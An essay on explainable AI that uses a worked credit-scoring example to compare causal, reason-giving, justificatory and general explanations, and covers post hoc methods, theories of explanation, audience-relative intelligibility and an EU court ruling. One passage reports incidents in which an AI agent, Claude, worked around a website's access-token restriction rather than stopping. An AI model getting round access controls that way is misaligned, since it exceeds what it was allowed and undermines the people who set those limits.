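# Explaining why an AI model produced a given output: intelligibility, intentional explanation and levels of description

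## What is being asked when someone asks why a model gave an output

Explaining an AI model's output means saying why the model produced it. An output is anything a model produces on one occasion, such as a classification, a score, a text or an action. A person whose bank has refused them a loan may want such an explanation, as may a doctor whose software has misread a scan or an engineer whose software agent has deleted the wrong files. The field that studies these questions is called explainable AI, or XAI. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the name to a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, but the work began earlier. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a substantial component for explaining its advice. Philosophers have since brought in debates about scientific explanation and reasons for action. Researchers still disagree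 about what a good explanation contains, whom it has to satisfy, and whether it should describe a computation or cite what the model believed and wanted.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "why", which people use to ask for quite different things.

### Models, weights and outputs

A trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes how developers usually obtain one. They collect past cases with known answers, use an optimisation procedure to find a function that reproduces those answers with little error, and then test the function on cases they had held back. In many current systems the function is a neural network, which consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum after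 one more simple operation. During training, the procedure repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, so nobody chooses the weights by hand.

Being able to read all of a network's numbers may not help someone understand its output. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) tells the story of Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550 out of 1,000. The bank shows her a diagram of ten layers with 128 neurons each and about 150,000 weighted connections. It explains that the network learned from millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and lets her watch the 100,000 or so numbers that represent her pass through the layers to produce 550. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her credit. The bank's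 staff cannot answer, and although they can find her income and card payments among the inputs, they cannot tell her how the network assesses them.

The engineers who built such a network are not much better off than Lucie. Training selects weights for the accuracy of the final score, so nothing in the procedure makes a single neuron represent something people have a word for. What one weight contributes also depends on the other weights and the input, so engineers learn little by looking at weights one at a time, and there are too many to follow together. Räz points out that one could in principle cite the whole history of an output, including the model, the training data and where all of it came from, but that nobody could understand it all.

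This is a different problem from secrecy. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) reproduces the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's definition of a black box as a model whose function is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Disclosure would remove only the secrecy, and Lucie's bank had already disclosed everything.

### Two cases

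A much smaller credit model makes the differences between explanations easier to see. Suppose that a bank scores applicants with this formula:

Score = 50 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 40 × share of income going to debt − 8 × number of late payments

The bank accepts anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, spends 45% of it on debt and has two late payments on record. Her score is 50 + 20 − 18 − 16 = 36, so the bank refuses her. With one late payment she would have scored 44, still too low, and with none she would have scored 52 and got the loan.

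Now suppose the bank replaces the formula with a large neural network that computes nearly the same function. The applicant's circumstances and the inputs are unchanged, and she gets the same refusal. But the network computes her score using a great many weights, and no single weight determines how much a late payment lowers it.

The other case is an agent, a language model that can act through software, for instance by opening web pages and running commands. Its user asks for some figures, but the website releases them only to holders of an access token. The agent works around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's model Claude did this.

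### Four requests that share a word

The applicant who asks why may want to know the **cause**, meaning what produced the score of 36 and what would have changed it. Under the formula, her debts took off 18 points and her late payments 16, and she would have passed without the late payments. Even a request for the cause can need narrowing. Räz finds several questions in "Why did this person get this prediction?" Someone may want to know which input the bank used, which would matter most if a clerk had entered two late payments that never happened. Someone else may ask which model the bank used, perhaps to challenge the choice. A person who plans to apply again will want to know which inputs close to her own the model would accept.

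Martens and colleagues add that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can predict default accurately from proxies that do not cause it. An applicant may therefore receive a correct explanation of what affected her score without learning anything about her finances.

With the agent, people are more likely to ask for the model's **reasons**. Philosophers call the consideration for which someone acted a motivating reason, and distinguish it from other things that explain the act. Cappelen and Dever quote an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez in which John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's reason is the betrayal, which is a fact about Peter. John's knowledge of the betrayal also explains the punch, but that is a fact about John and not what he is punching Peter for. In the agent's case, a possible reason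 is that the user needed the figures, and a possible cause is that training had rewarded finished tasks. Both could be correct, but only the request for a reason assumes that the model can act for reasons. Hardly anyone would assume that of the credit formula, but whether it is true of language-model agents is disputed.

A **justification** has to show that the output was right. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes explanation from justification in legal decisions. An explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification also gives the reasons why the decision is the right and just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives an example in which the reason that justifies an action is not the one that motivates it. In the example, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of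 the tax and is therefore a normative reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor could introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The fact about obesity would still favour the tax, but she would not have acted on it.

The bank can be in a similar position. Its staff might defend the refusal by arguing that people who spend 45% of their income on debt often default. That argument could be sound even if the debt figure had almost no influence on the network's score. Conversely, the applicant can learn that each late payment lowered her score by exactly eight points and still not know whether a late phone bill should lower it that much. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) draws this distinction between "why" questions and "why-should" questions.

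Many early expert systems, programs that worked from explicit rules, explained their outputs by stating those rules in words. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), this proved inadequate, and researchers began to give arguments for the decision as well, which some of them credited with better adoption. The review also warns that relying too much on justification can turn explanation into persuasion. This warning seems fair, because a justification can persuade people without accurately describing the process that produced the output.

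Some people who ask about one output want a **general account** of how the system works, as a regulator would when deciding whether to permit the credit formula. The formula is its own general account, and it also answers every individual question, because anyone can put in the numbers. Räz describes the relation between the general account and the individual answers as deductive, since complete information about a function entails what it would have returned for any other input. For a large network, the general account that people can follow is much less detailed. Lucie's bank gave her an accurate one, about layers and training on old cases, but it didn't explain why she had been given 550.

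### Explainability and interpretability

The field's two main technical terms, explainability and interpretability, do not match these requests exactly. *Post-hoc vs ante-hoc explanations* (Retzlaff, Angerschmid and colleagues, 2024) defines explainability as an approach that provides "understandable justifications for the decisions made by an AI model". It answers questions like "Why did the model make this decision?" from a user's perspective. The paper defines interpretability as understanding the model's "inner workings and mechanisms" from the perspective of a developer or researcher, which answers the question "How does the model work?" *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian List, quotes both definitions and suggests that interpretability might focus somewhat more on low-level mechanisms.

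Under this definition, interpretability is close to the request for a general account. Explainability is harder to classify, because its definition refers to justifications but the sample question is most naturally answered with a cause or a reason. A bank could fully answer that question by tracing a refusal to its cause, without justifying the refusal.

Other authors use the words differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, comes close to swapping them, saying that explainability can answer how a system made a decision and interpretability can answer why. Zschech and colleagues compare the definitions in thirteen works, which vary widely. Tim Miller treats the two words as equivalent. For Rudin, an interpretable model is one whose form developers have constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits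 what is known about the domain, while an explanation is a separate model that copies most of a black box's behaviour. Räz puts all of explainable AI under interpretability.

Authors use "how" and "why" differently. In Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a how-question is about the causes without which a single event would not have happened. For Retzlaff and colleagues, "how" is about the workings of the whole model. Working out which of the four requests an author is trying to meet is therefore more useful than relying on either term.

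### Post hoc methods

Retzlaff and colleagues also distinguish explanations by when they become available. Some models, such as the credit formula, are readable by design, which they call ante-hoc explainability. For models that aren't, such as the large network, researchers have to construct a post hoc explanation after training. Three families of post hoc methods are common.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down compared with a reference case. To get this number, SHAP, a widely used method, averages the input's effect over the different orders in which the inputs could be added.

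A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually a small one, that would have led to a different output. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might be told that she would have got it if she had made all her payments on time.

A simplified surrogate is a second model, such as a short formula or a list of rules, that researchers fit to the original model's outputs. It may imitate the original across all inputs or only for inputs similar to the one being explained.

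All of these methods leave choices to the person who applies them, and the credit formula shows how those choices affect the explanation. Attribution, for example, requires a reference applicant, and different references can give different results without any error in the calculation. Compared with an applicant who has zero in every field, and who would score 50 and pass, the refused applicant gains 20 points for income and loses 18 for debts and 16 for late payments. Debt looks like the main obstacle. If the reference is instead the bank's average applicant, who earns 3,000 euros, spends 30% of it on debt, has one late payment and scores 60, the refused applicant is 24 points short. Income then accounts for 10 of the missing points, late payments for 8 and debt for only 6.

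The formula would work well as a surrogate, since its scores nearly match those of the large network and it would predict the refusal. But matching scores do not establish that anything inside the network multiplies late payments by eight, so the formula could fail as a faithful explanation, one that describes what actually produced the output. Martens and colleagues give a cruder example of unfaithfulness, in which an explanation includes "employment stability" although the credit model does not use it.

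Counterfactuals can mislead when they hold fixed something that would change in practice. Instead of clearing her late payments, the applicant could have reached 50 with a debt share of 10% or an income of 3,400 euros. The income figure is correct for the formula if everything else stays fixed, including her debt share of 45%. But a raise would not increase her debts. If she kept paying 900 euros a month, her debt share would fall as her income rose, and she would pass at about 2,860 euros. A target of 3,400 euros would be about 540 euros a month too high.

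## What makes an explanation satisfactory

The target of 3,400 euros was correct under the formula but a bad guide for the applicant, so she needs an explanation that is more than true. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed that an explanation should also make clear why one outcome occurred rather than another, cite what made a difference, pick out a few causes, be brief and help the listener make predictions. The credit refusal is a good test case for these conditions because anyone can check the arithmetic.

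### Truth and derivation from laws

The truth condition excludes unfaithful explanations. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, regard faithfulness as necessary for a trustworthy explanation. Philosophers of science call the demand for truth the factivity condition. It is part of the deductive-nomological theory, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. On this theory, to explain an event is to deduce it from one or more general laws and a description of the circumstances. All the premises must be true, and the deduction must fail without the laws.

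The refusal fits this pattern if the formula and the pass mark of 50 may stand in for laws. Together with the applicant's income, debts and late payments, they entail a score of 36 and a refusal. But some valid deductions explain nothing. From the formula, her score, her income and her late payments, one can deduce that she spends 45% of her income on debt, yet her score is not the reason she has debts. If she applied on a Tuesday, one can also deduce the refusal from the true premise that the bank refuses everyone who scores below 50 and applies on a Tuesday, but the day did not affect the decision. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) discusses the textbook example of such an irrelevant premise, in which salt dissolves after someone has put a hex on it.

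### Difference-making and mechanism

James Woodward's interventionist theory deals with both problems. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X alone, from outside, would change Y. Explaining Y then amounts to showing how it would have turned out under such changes. If a clerk overwrote the applicant's score of 36 with a 52, her debts would stay the same. Having no late payments would have helped her, but applying on a Wednesday would not have.

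Whether a factor made a difference depends on what one wants to explain. Removing one of the applicant's two late payments would change her score but not the refusal. Several factors can also make a difference to the same outcome, since a large enough change in her income, her debts or her late payments would have got her the loan.

Other causal theories explain an event by describing the process that led to it. Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions behind it. A later group, the new mechanists, look for the parts and activities that regularly produce it. One could in principle follow the refusal from the clerk's keyboard through the bank's processor to the printed letter. Every step of that account might be true, yet the applicant could read it all without learning whether her late payments mattered.

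### Contrast

Suppose the applicant's colleague has the same income and also has two late payments, but spends only 10% of her income on debt. The colleague scored exactly 50 and got a loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her colleague, the answer is the applicant's debts. Now suppose the bank had lent to the applicant a year earlier, when her income and debt share were the same but she had no late payments. If she asks why it refused her this year and not last year, the answer is her late payments. Both answers are true of the same refusal, but each fits only one of the questions.

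A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on such questions in 1980. In his view, every explanation answers a why-question, and the context of the question determines both the alternatives and what counts as relevant to choosing between them. This accounts for how feature attribution could identify either debt or income as the applicant's main obstacle, depending on the reference applicant. The two attributions do not contradict each other, because they answer different contrastive questions.

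Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that if context alone determines what is relevant, then anything can explain anything, and even the applicant's star sign could count as an explanation. This is a good objection, but it does not defeat van Fraassen's account of contrast, because we can let context set the alternatives and still require the answer to cite something that made the difference between them.

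### The explanations people give and accept

Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* covers more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller thought the review was necessary because explainable AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, and the people who know a model best are poor judges of what helps a lay user.

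Miller's review found that people ask why one event happened instead of some other event, which he calls the foil. They rarely expect the complete cause. They select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and their selection is biased, for instance towards causes that are unusual or that someone could have controlled. Citing probabilities works less well than citing causes. A loan applicant who hears that most people with her profile default will probably not be satisfied unless she also hears what causes the pattern. Explanation is also social, because speakers fit it to what they think the listener already believes.

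In the applicant's case, all of this favours citing the late payments to explain the refusal. They are unusual, she could perhaps have avoided them, and a short letter can explain them. But under the formula, her debts lowered her score more. The bank's choice of pass mark is also a cause, since she would have got the loan if the mark had been 35, though a bank is unlikely to mention this in its letter.

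So the review is good evidence about which explanations people will accept, but much weaker evidence about which they should accept. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez makes a similar complaint about pragmatic theories such as van Fraassen's, which Miller and others have drawn on. He says that people who apply these theories to AI tend to study how the word "explanation" is used "without much normative concern".

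The credit formula is a complete account and fits on one line. A complete account of the large network would include all its weights, so a brief one has to leave things out or distort them. Much of the philosophical dispute about explaining models is about whether these omissions and distortions are acceptable.

### Support for prediction

Suppose the bank tells the applicant only that she would have passed with no late payments. She cannot work out from this whether she would pass if she cleared one of them and cut her debt share to 35%. If she knows that each late payment lowers her score by 8 points and each tenth of her income spent on debt lowers it by 4, she can work out that she would score 48 and fail, and that a debt share of 30% would be just enough to pass.

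Páez, following the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, holds that understanding a system consists in being able to say correctly what would happen if things were different. Researchers can test this ability. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that Páez describes, people who saw only counterfactuals did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at identifying the factor that had decided the system's advice or at predicting its advice in new situations. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. Such tests are uncommon. Only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study, according to a survey that Páez cites.

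### Whether the standard theories apply to neural networks

Erasmus and colleagues argue that the theories of Hempel, Salmon and the new mechanists already cover neural networks of any size. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, and that matched expert assessments on 77% of test images. On Hempel's theory, we would explain one classification by listing every weight and connection and the numbers that encode the image, adding the rule that the network assigns the most probable class, and deducing the result. For a mechanist, the nodes and layers would be the parts of the mechanism, and their signalling would be its activity.

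The list would be enormous, but Erasmus and colleagues think complexity can make an explanation hard to understand without making it any less of an explanation. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred laws that jointly entail that law. By this standard, Lucie's bank had explained her credit score when it let her watch the numbers pass through the layers. She lacked an interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as a more understandable explanation that someone derives from another one.

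Páez replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown. If the word means a true account that somebody can state, Páez denies that anyone can give one for an opaque network. One reason is that Hempel did not count a finite list of particular facts as a law, and a list of weights is such a list. Another is that many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well, so Páez concludes that nobody can verify which setting produced the output.

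The argument about verification does not seem to work. The training data do not determine the weights, but the bank does not need to infer the weights from the data, because it can read them from the file where it stores them. The argument about laws is stronger, but Páez also writes that a trained model is akin to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many inputs. This seems the better description, since the weights entail a score even for people who have not applied yet.

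Woodward's theory would avoid the question, because it requires only a generalisation that still holds when someone changes the inputs. Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not use it. They rejected it because Woodward wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", and they want to keep satisfaction out of the definition. On balance, they seem right that the full derivation explains the output, even though it is useless to Lucie.

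### Simplified models and the truth condition

A surrogate is more useful to her, but it is strictly speaking false. Rudin argues that this is unavoidable, since a surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, states this worry as an argument. A surrogate computes a different function from the original model, and its outputs do not always match the original's. A model with these two defects probably gives no significant understanding of the original, so surrogates give no significant understanding.

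Fleisher accepts both defects but denies that they prevent understanding, because scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. The more complicated van der Waals equation accounts for their interactions, but a student who learns the ideal gas law still comes to understand something about gases. Similarly, biologists use a model that assumes asexual reproduction and an infinite population to explain why vampire bats share blood with unsuccessful hunters.

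Fleisher's main example from AI is LIME, a method that builds a simple surrogate model to approximate the original model around one output. For a refused loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different salary or debt total, and runs each through the original model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application. Fleisher argues that the surrogate has the features that make idealisations useful, because it is simple, concentrates on the causal patterns that matter to the person asking, and signals that some factors made no important difference by setting their weights to zero. In one case, people could learn from LIME that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, even though the classifier does not compute a weighted sum.

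The comparison with gases is limited because users of a surrogate often don't know when it fails, or whether what it leaves out is negligible the rest of the time. Physicists know both, at least roughly, about the ideal gas law, which leaves out molecular interactions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that science has never required strict truth, but asks how to tell an idealisation from a deceptive distortion. Sullivan examines leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods, concludes that they are subject to "idealization failure", and suggests remedies.

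Páez and Fleisher disagree less than they may appear to. Páez holds that surrogates cannot be explanations because they are false, but that they can be "true enough", in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase, to give understanding. Páez would therefore speak of "understandable" rather than "explainable" AI. Fleisher, who also draws on Elgin, takes an explanation to be information about causal patterns that helps an audience to understand, so a surrogate can supply one. On Fleisher's view, a bank may simplify how its network computes a score, but it must name the right factor. If it justifies refusing the applicant by saying that her income was too low, her income must really have driven the decision.

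### Causal and mathematical explanation

Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that the factors said to drive a model's decision cannot, strictly speaking, cause it, because a trained model is a mathematical function and software is an abstract specification that many machines can carry out. Electrical charges in the bank's computer cause other charges, but nothing causes the formula to yield 36 for the applicant's numbers, just as nothing causes 2 + 2 to equal 4. Páez likewise regards it as an analogy to say that signals in a network cause its output, whereas Erasmus and colleagues mean it literally.

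Buijsman nevertheless keeps most of Woodward's theory, because one can still change an input, hold the others fixed and see what the function returns. The difficulty is that causes explain their effects and not the reverse, while one can work through an equation in either direction, as the deduction of the applicant's debts from her score showed. Software that produces counterfactual explanations also works backwards from output to input. Buijsman solves this by appealing to the order in which a program executes. Any computer that runs the formula needs the income before it can calculate the score, so the score depends on the income and not the other way round.

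The order in which a model executes its steps is irrelevant to some questions. A regulator might ask why a bank cannot make its credit model fair to two groups by three common statistical measures at once. Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that this is impossible except in special cases, such as when both groups default equally often. The bank can answer by citing this theorem, without mentioning any of the model's weights or inputs. Buijsman calls this an explanation by constraint.

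How much the dispute matters depends on what is being explained. It is a mathematical fact that the formula assigns 36 to certain numbers. The bank's refusal of this applicant on a particular day is an event, which can have ordinary causes such as a clerk's typing error. When the hardware and code work properly, a mathematical explanation and a causal one will refer to the same inputs. But if a faulty memory chip had turned a 52 into a 36, only a causal explanation would account for the refusal.

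### Testing an explanation

Whichever theory one prefers, an explanation of a network's output starts out as a hypothesis. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that explanations drawn from XAI methods should meet the standard of scientific ones, which means they must make testable predictions. An explanation must be precise enough for researchers to say under what conditions they would reject it. Otherwise it may be like the "just so stories" that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in evolutionary biology, where someone can invent a purpose for any trait. Clark, Zhumagambetov and colleagues (2024) argue that popular XAI methods cannot reliably answer important questions about a model, its training data or a given input.

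A good test separates rival explanations that fit the existing evidence equally well. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a new piece of evidence E:

Explanatory power = [P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)] ÷ [P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)]

It runs from 1, when H explains E perfectly, through 0, when H is irrelevant, to −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

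Suppose another lender also refuses her, using a network whose inputs include the applicant's postcode. Its staff think the network marked her down either for her late payments or for her postcode, which is in a district where late payments are common. Past refusals fit both hypotheses, so the staff run her application again with the same postcode but no late payments. Beforehand, they consider the hypotheses equally likely, and they give acceptance a probability of 0.95 if late payments were responsible and 0.05 if the postcode was. The probability of the late-payment hypothesis then rises to 0.95 if the network accepts her and falls to 0.05 if it refuses her. The explanatory power of that hypothesis for an acceptance is (0.95 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, and that of the postcode hypothesis is −0.9.

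Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in using models to explain the world, where testing an explanation takes more work. In one of their cases, chemists trained models to recognise compounds that act on two biological targets at once. An attribution method indicated that the models were relying on a caffeine structure in some of the molecules. The chemists then searched the literature and found an earlier study of different caffeine-based compounds that also acted on both targets. In another case, heatmaps from a network that classifies tumours highlighted the regions pathologists would have expected. Boge and Mosig do not count this as a test, because the pathologists' existing theory had shaped the explanation.

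### A satisfying explanation that is false

Now suppose the second lender never reruns the application. Its staff instead fit a short formula, which leaves out the postcode, to the network's scores for past applicants. Since people in the low-scoring districts also tend to have more late payments, the formula gives late payments a heavy weight and reproduces most of the network's scores. The lender writes to the applicant that she was refused the loan because of her two late payments and would have got it with a clean record. In fact, the network gave her a low score because of her postcode, and she would have been refused even with a clean record.

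She would probably be satisfied with this letter. It is short and contrastive, it cites an unusual cause that she could have controlled, and it fits what most people believe about lenders. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue, with support from a user study, that people are vulnerable to deceptive explanations that follow the field's best practice. The letter could mislead her even if nobody at the lender meant it to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces misleading explanations to technical limitations, cognitive biases and organisational priorities as well as malice.

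The letter fails the truth condition. It also fails the difference-making condition, because removing the late payments would not have changed the refusal. The lender could not defend its formula as an idealisation, because leaving out the postcode sets the decisive factor to zero. Contrast, selection and brevity do not rule out the letter, and neither does success in predicting the scores of ordinary applicants, because postcodes and late payments go together among them. Testability alone would not rule it out either, since the letter makes a clear prediction, but the lender could have tested that prediction and found the mistake by running the model once. As things stand, the applicant will test it when she applies again with a clean record.

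## How intelligibility depends on who is asking

The applicant who received that letter wanted to know how to get a loan next time. The loan officer who handled her case and the engineers who maintain the network want explanations for other purposes, so an answer that helps one of them may be useless to the others. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, conclude that a model is intelligible only to a particular person, to the degree that this person can draw the inferences their goals require.

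Zhou and Danks use this point against a common argument that requiring intelligibility reduces accuracy. According to that argument, only some models in a large set are intelligible, so the best of those can at most match the most accurate model in the whole set, and will usually fall short of it. They object that this treats accuracy as the only thing anyone wants from a model. They agree that someone who wants only accuracy has no reason to ask for an explanation. But knowing that the lender's network is usually right would be of very little use to the applicant.

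### Three groups and the answers they need

Zhou and Danks divide people into three groups by their goals. Affectees have a stake in the output but do not operate the system, users operate it to get something done, and engineers build or change it. Anyone who wants to understand the system's inner workings counts as an engineer, whatever their job title, and a person can move from one group to another.

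The applicant is an affectee. She cannot rebuild the bank's model and controls at most the information that goes into it. She therefore needs **difference-making intelligibility**, which means knowing how different inputs would have changed the output. Under the credit formula, the bank could tell her: "You scored 36 and needed 50. With no late payments you would have scored 52. With one late payment, you would also have had to bring your debts down to 30% of your income."

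This answer doesn't depend on how the bank's computer arrives at the score. Zhou and Danks illustrate the point with the function x² − y², which infinitely many algorithms can compute. One program might square both numbers and subtract, while another multiplies x + y by x − y. Both return 16 for 5 and 3, and someone who only supplies the numbers doesn't need to know which program is running. Similarly, if the bank used the large network, it could give the applicant much the same answer once it had run the altered applications through that network.

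The loan officer is a user and needs **function-based intelligibility**, which means knowing what the system is for and under which conditions it works well. The bank might tell the officer, "The score estimates the risk that a salaried applicant will default within two years. We have not tested it on self-employed people, so assess them yourself." A list of changes that would have raised one applicant's score would not include this warning. Developers who kept design documents can usually take this information from them.

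Some evidence suggests that users do ask how a model was developed and what it is for. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) describes a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

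Engineers need **causal-process intelligibility**, because they have to change what happens between input and output. Suppose customers complain that a late phone bill counts as heavily as a late mortgage payment. With the formula, an engineer can see that one term subtracts eight points for any late payment, and can split it into two terms. With the large network, the engineer would have to find which training cases led to this behaviour, which internal parts produce it, and what else would change if those parts were changed. Zhou and Danks wrote in 2020 that deep networks were almost never intelligible in this way with the methods then available. They also pointed out that affectees and users don't need these details, so companies can keep them confidential without depriving either group.

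That last claim is too quick. An applicant who suspects that the bank has given her a false account of its model cannot check it by herself, and whoever checks it for her may need access to the model. Groups also match kinds of answer less closely than they seem to. The applicant may not want to change her inputs, and may instead want to argue that a late phone bill should not lose anyone eight points. She then needs the bank's justification as well. This looks like a goal missing from Zhou and Danks's list, which they do not claim is complete.

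### Explainability as a relation

Nyrup and Robinson include the audience and the purpose in their definition of explainability, which lets them avoid fixed groups. They start from the idea that explaining is an act of communication, which succeeds if it gives the audience some relevant understanding. They also take understanding to be the ability to draw inferences. A person who has memorised a textbook on computers, but cannot work out that a machine has stopped because its hard disk broke, does not understand computers.

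Under their definition, an explainer S can explain a phenomenon P to an audience A in a conversational context C to the extent that S can give A information that allows it to draw certain inferences about P. These are the inferences needed for the purposes that are salient in C.

In the credit case, P could be the refusal, S the bank's staff, A the applicant, and the purpose reapplying. The refusal is then highly explainable under the formula, because the applicant can use three numbers and a pass mark to work out the result of any change she might make. If P is the whole network, A is a regulator and the purpose is to decide whether to permit the network, the same staff may be unable to explain it. The bank and the regulator can therefore both be right when they disagree about whether the model is explainable.

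The definition includes the context C because the people discussing an explanation set its purpose, and the audience may not be among them. Nyrup and Robinson imagine that Mo's fridge has broken and that he wishes Jill were there, because she understands fridges. Mo is right about her if she could repair it, even if she doesn't want to. Similarly, a regulator may say that refusals must be explainable to applicants so that they can contest them, although most applicants only want to apply again. Other accounts, such as Carlos Zednik's, start from what each kind of stakeholder wants to know. Starting from the speaker's purpose makes it easier to see when a disagreement about explainability is really about what people should be able to do. The definition does not settle such disagreements, as Nyrup and Robinson acknowledge.

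Nyrup and Robinson name five obstacles that can help diagnose why an explanation has failed: secrecy, an audience without the technical vocabulary, complexity, the lack of a link between the model's terms and the audience's concepts, and missing knowledge of the subject. They distinguish the last two with a hypothetical system that predicts traffic jams from camera images. It uses a simple rule that more activity in a certain set of pixels makes congestion at one junction more likely.

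If those pixels are scattered over several cameras, engineers can state the rule without knowing what it refers to. If they all show the turn-off onto a main road leading to the junction, engineers can see why the rule works and ask whether it will still work if roadworks divert the traffic. If they show a car park in another part of the city, engineers know what the rule refers to but lack the knowledge of local traffic that could explain why it works.

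Lucie's bank had only removed the secrecy, so more information of the same kind would not have helped her. Nyrup and Robinson note that the remedy may be to simplify the system or teach the audience instead of explaining more.

Their main case shows why a simple model is not necessarily explainable. Researchers built a model to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness would recover within 12 months. It was right for 88% of the patients in its external validation data, and its developers called it interpretable. It is a linear function of nine inputs, which describe the patient's history and the activity of known brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson agree that this makes it highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier studies. They treat as a separate question whether it is explainable to a physician who is deciding whether to adopt it or reasoning about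 a particular patient.

### From conveying information to interacting

In the 2022 definition, information goes from the explainer to the audience. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) instead treats explanation as an interaction. It draws on Activity Theory, which studies what people do in terms of their goals, tools and surroundings, and on research into how people learn about AI. It applies the revised framework to feature attribution, interface design and classroom teaching. On this view, the quality of an explanation depends both on technical properties such as faithfulness and on how well the explanation suits the participants' goals, tools and contexts.

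The credit case suggests how the change might help. When the bank writes a letter, it has to anticipate what the applicant will want to know. If it gave her a web page where she could change her details and see the new score, she could find out that clearing one late payment is not enough, and then try a lower debt share. She would work out the explanation from the results of her changes rather than read it in any single sentence on the page.

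Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers study explanations as fixed objects while people experience them as conversations. They think an explanation's effectiveness depends partly on timing, tone, persona and the history of the conversation. They offer this as a provocation with three illustrative scenarios, so it is a proposal about what to study. Worryingly, a friendly tone could also make a bad explanation more effective. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026), in *Better Together?*, similarly found that groups of AI novices could pool their thinking about an explanation but relied heavily on social dynamics, while novices working alone concentrated better but had nobody to discuss it with.

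### The audience and purpose in EU law

A court that has to decide whether a company has explained enough must settle who the explanation is for and what purpose it serves, which philosophers can leave open. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, faced this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

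When CK asked how her credit score was calculated, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false. An expert appointed by the court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

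The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of this right is to let people use two other rights, to express their view of the decision and to contest it. CK was therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company must give this explanation even when the processing is complex. The court ruled out both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" and a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

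In Nyrup and Robinson's terms, the judgment makes the company the explainer, the person concerned the audience, and contesting the decision the purpose. Lucie's bank would have failed the judges' test because it showed her every step. The judges decided what a company owes a particular person, not what explains an output, so their ruling does not refute Erasmus and colleagues' claim that the complete derivation explains Lucie's score.

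The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), reports that communicating "an algorithm" is not enough. It omits the judgment's word "complex", and the omission matters to anyone applying the ruling. The judgment's wording seems to leave room for a bank that uses a three-term formula to send it to an applicant with her numbers filled in, because she could follow the sum.

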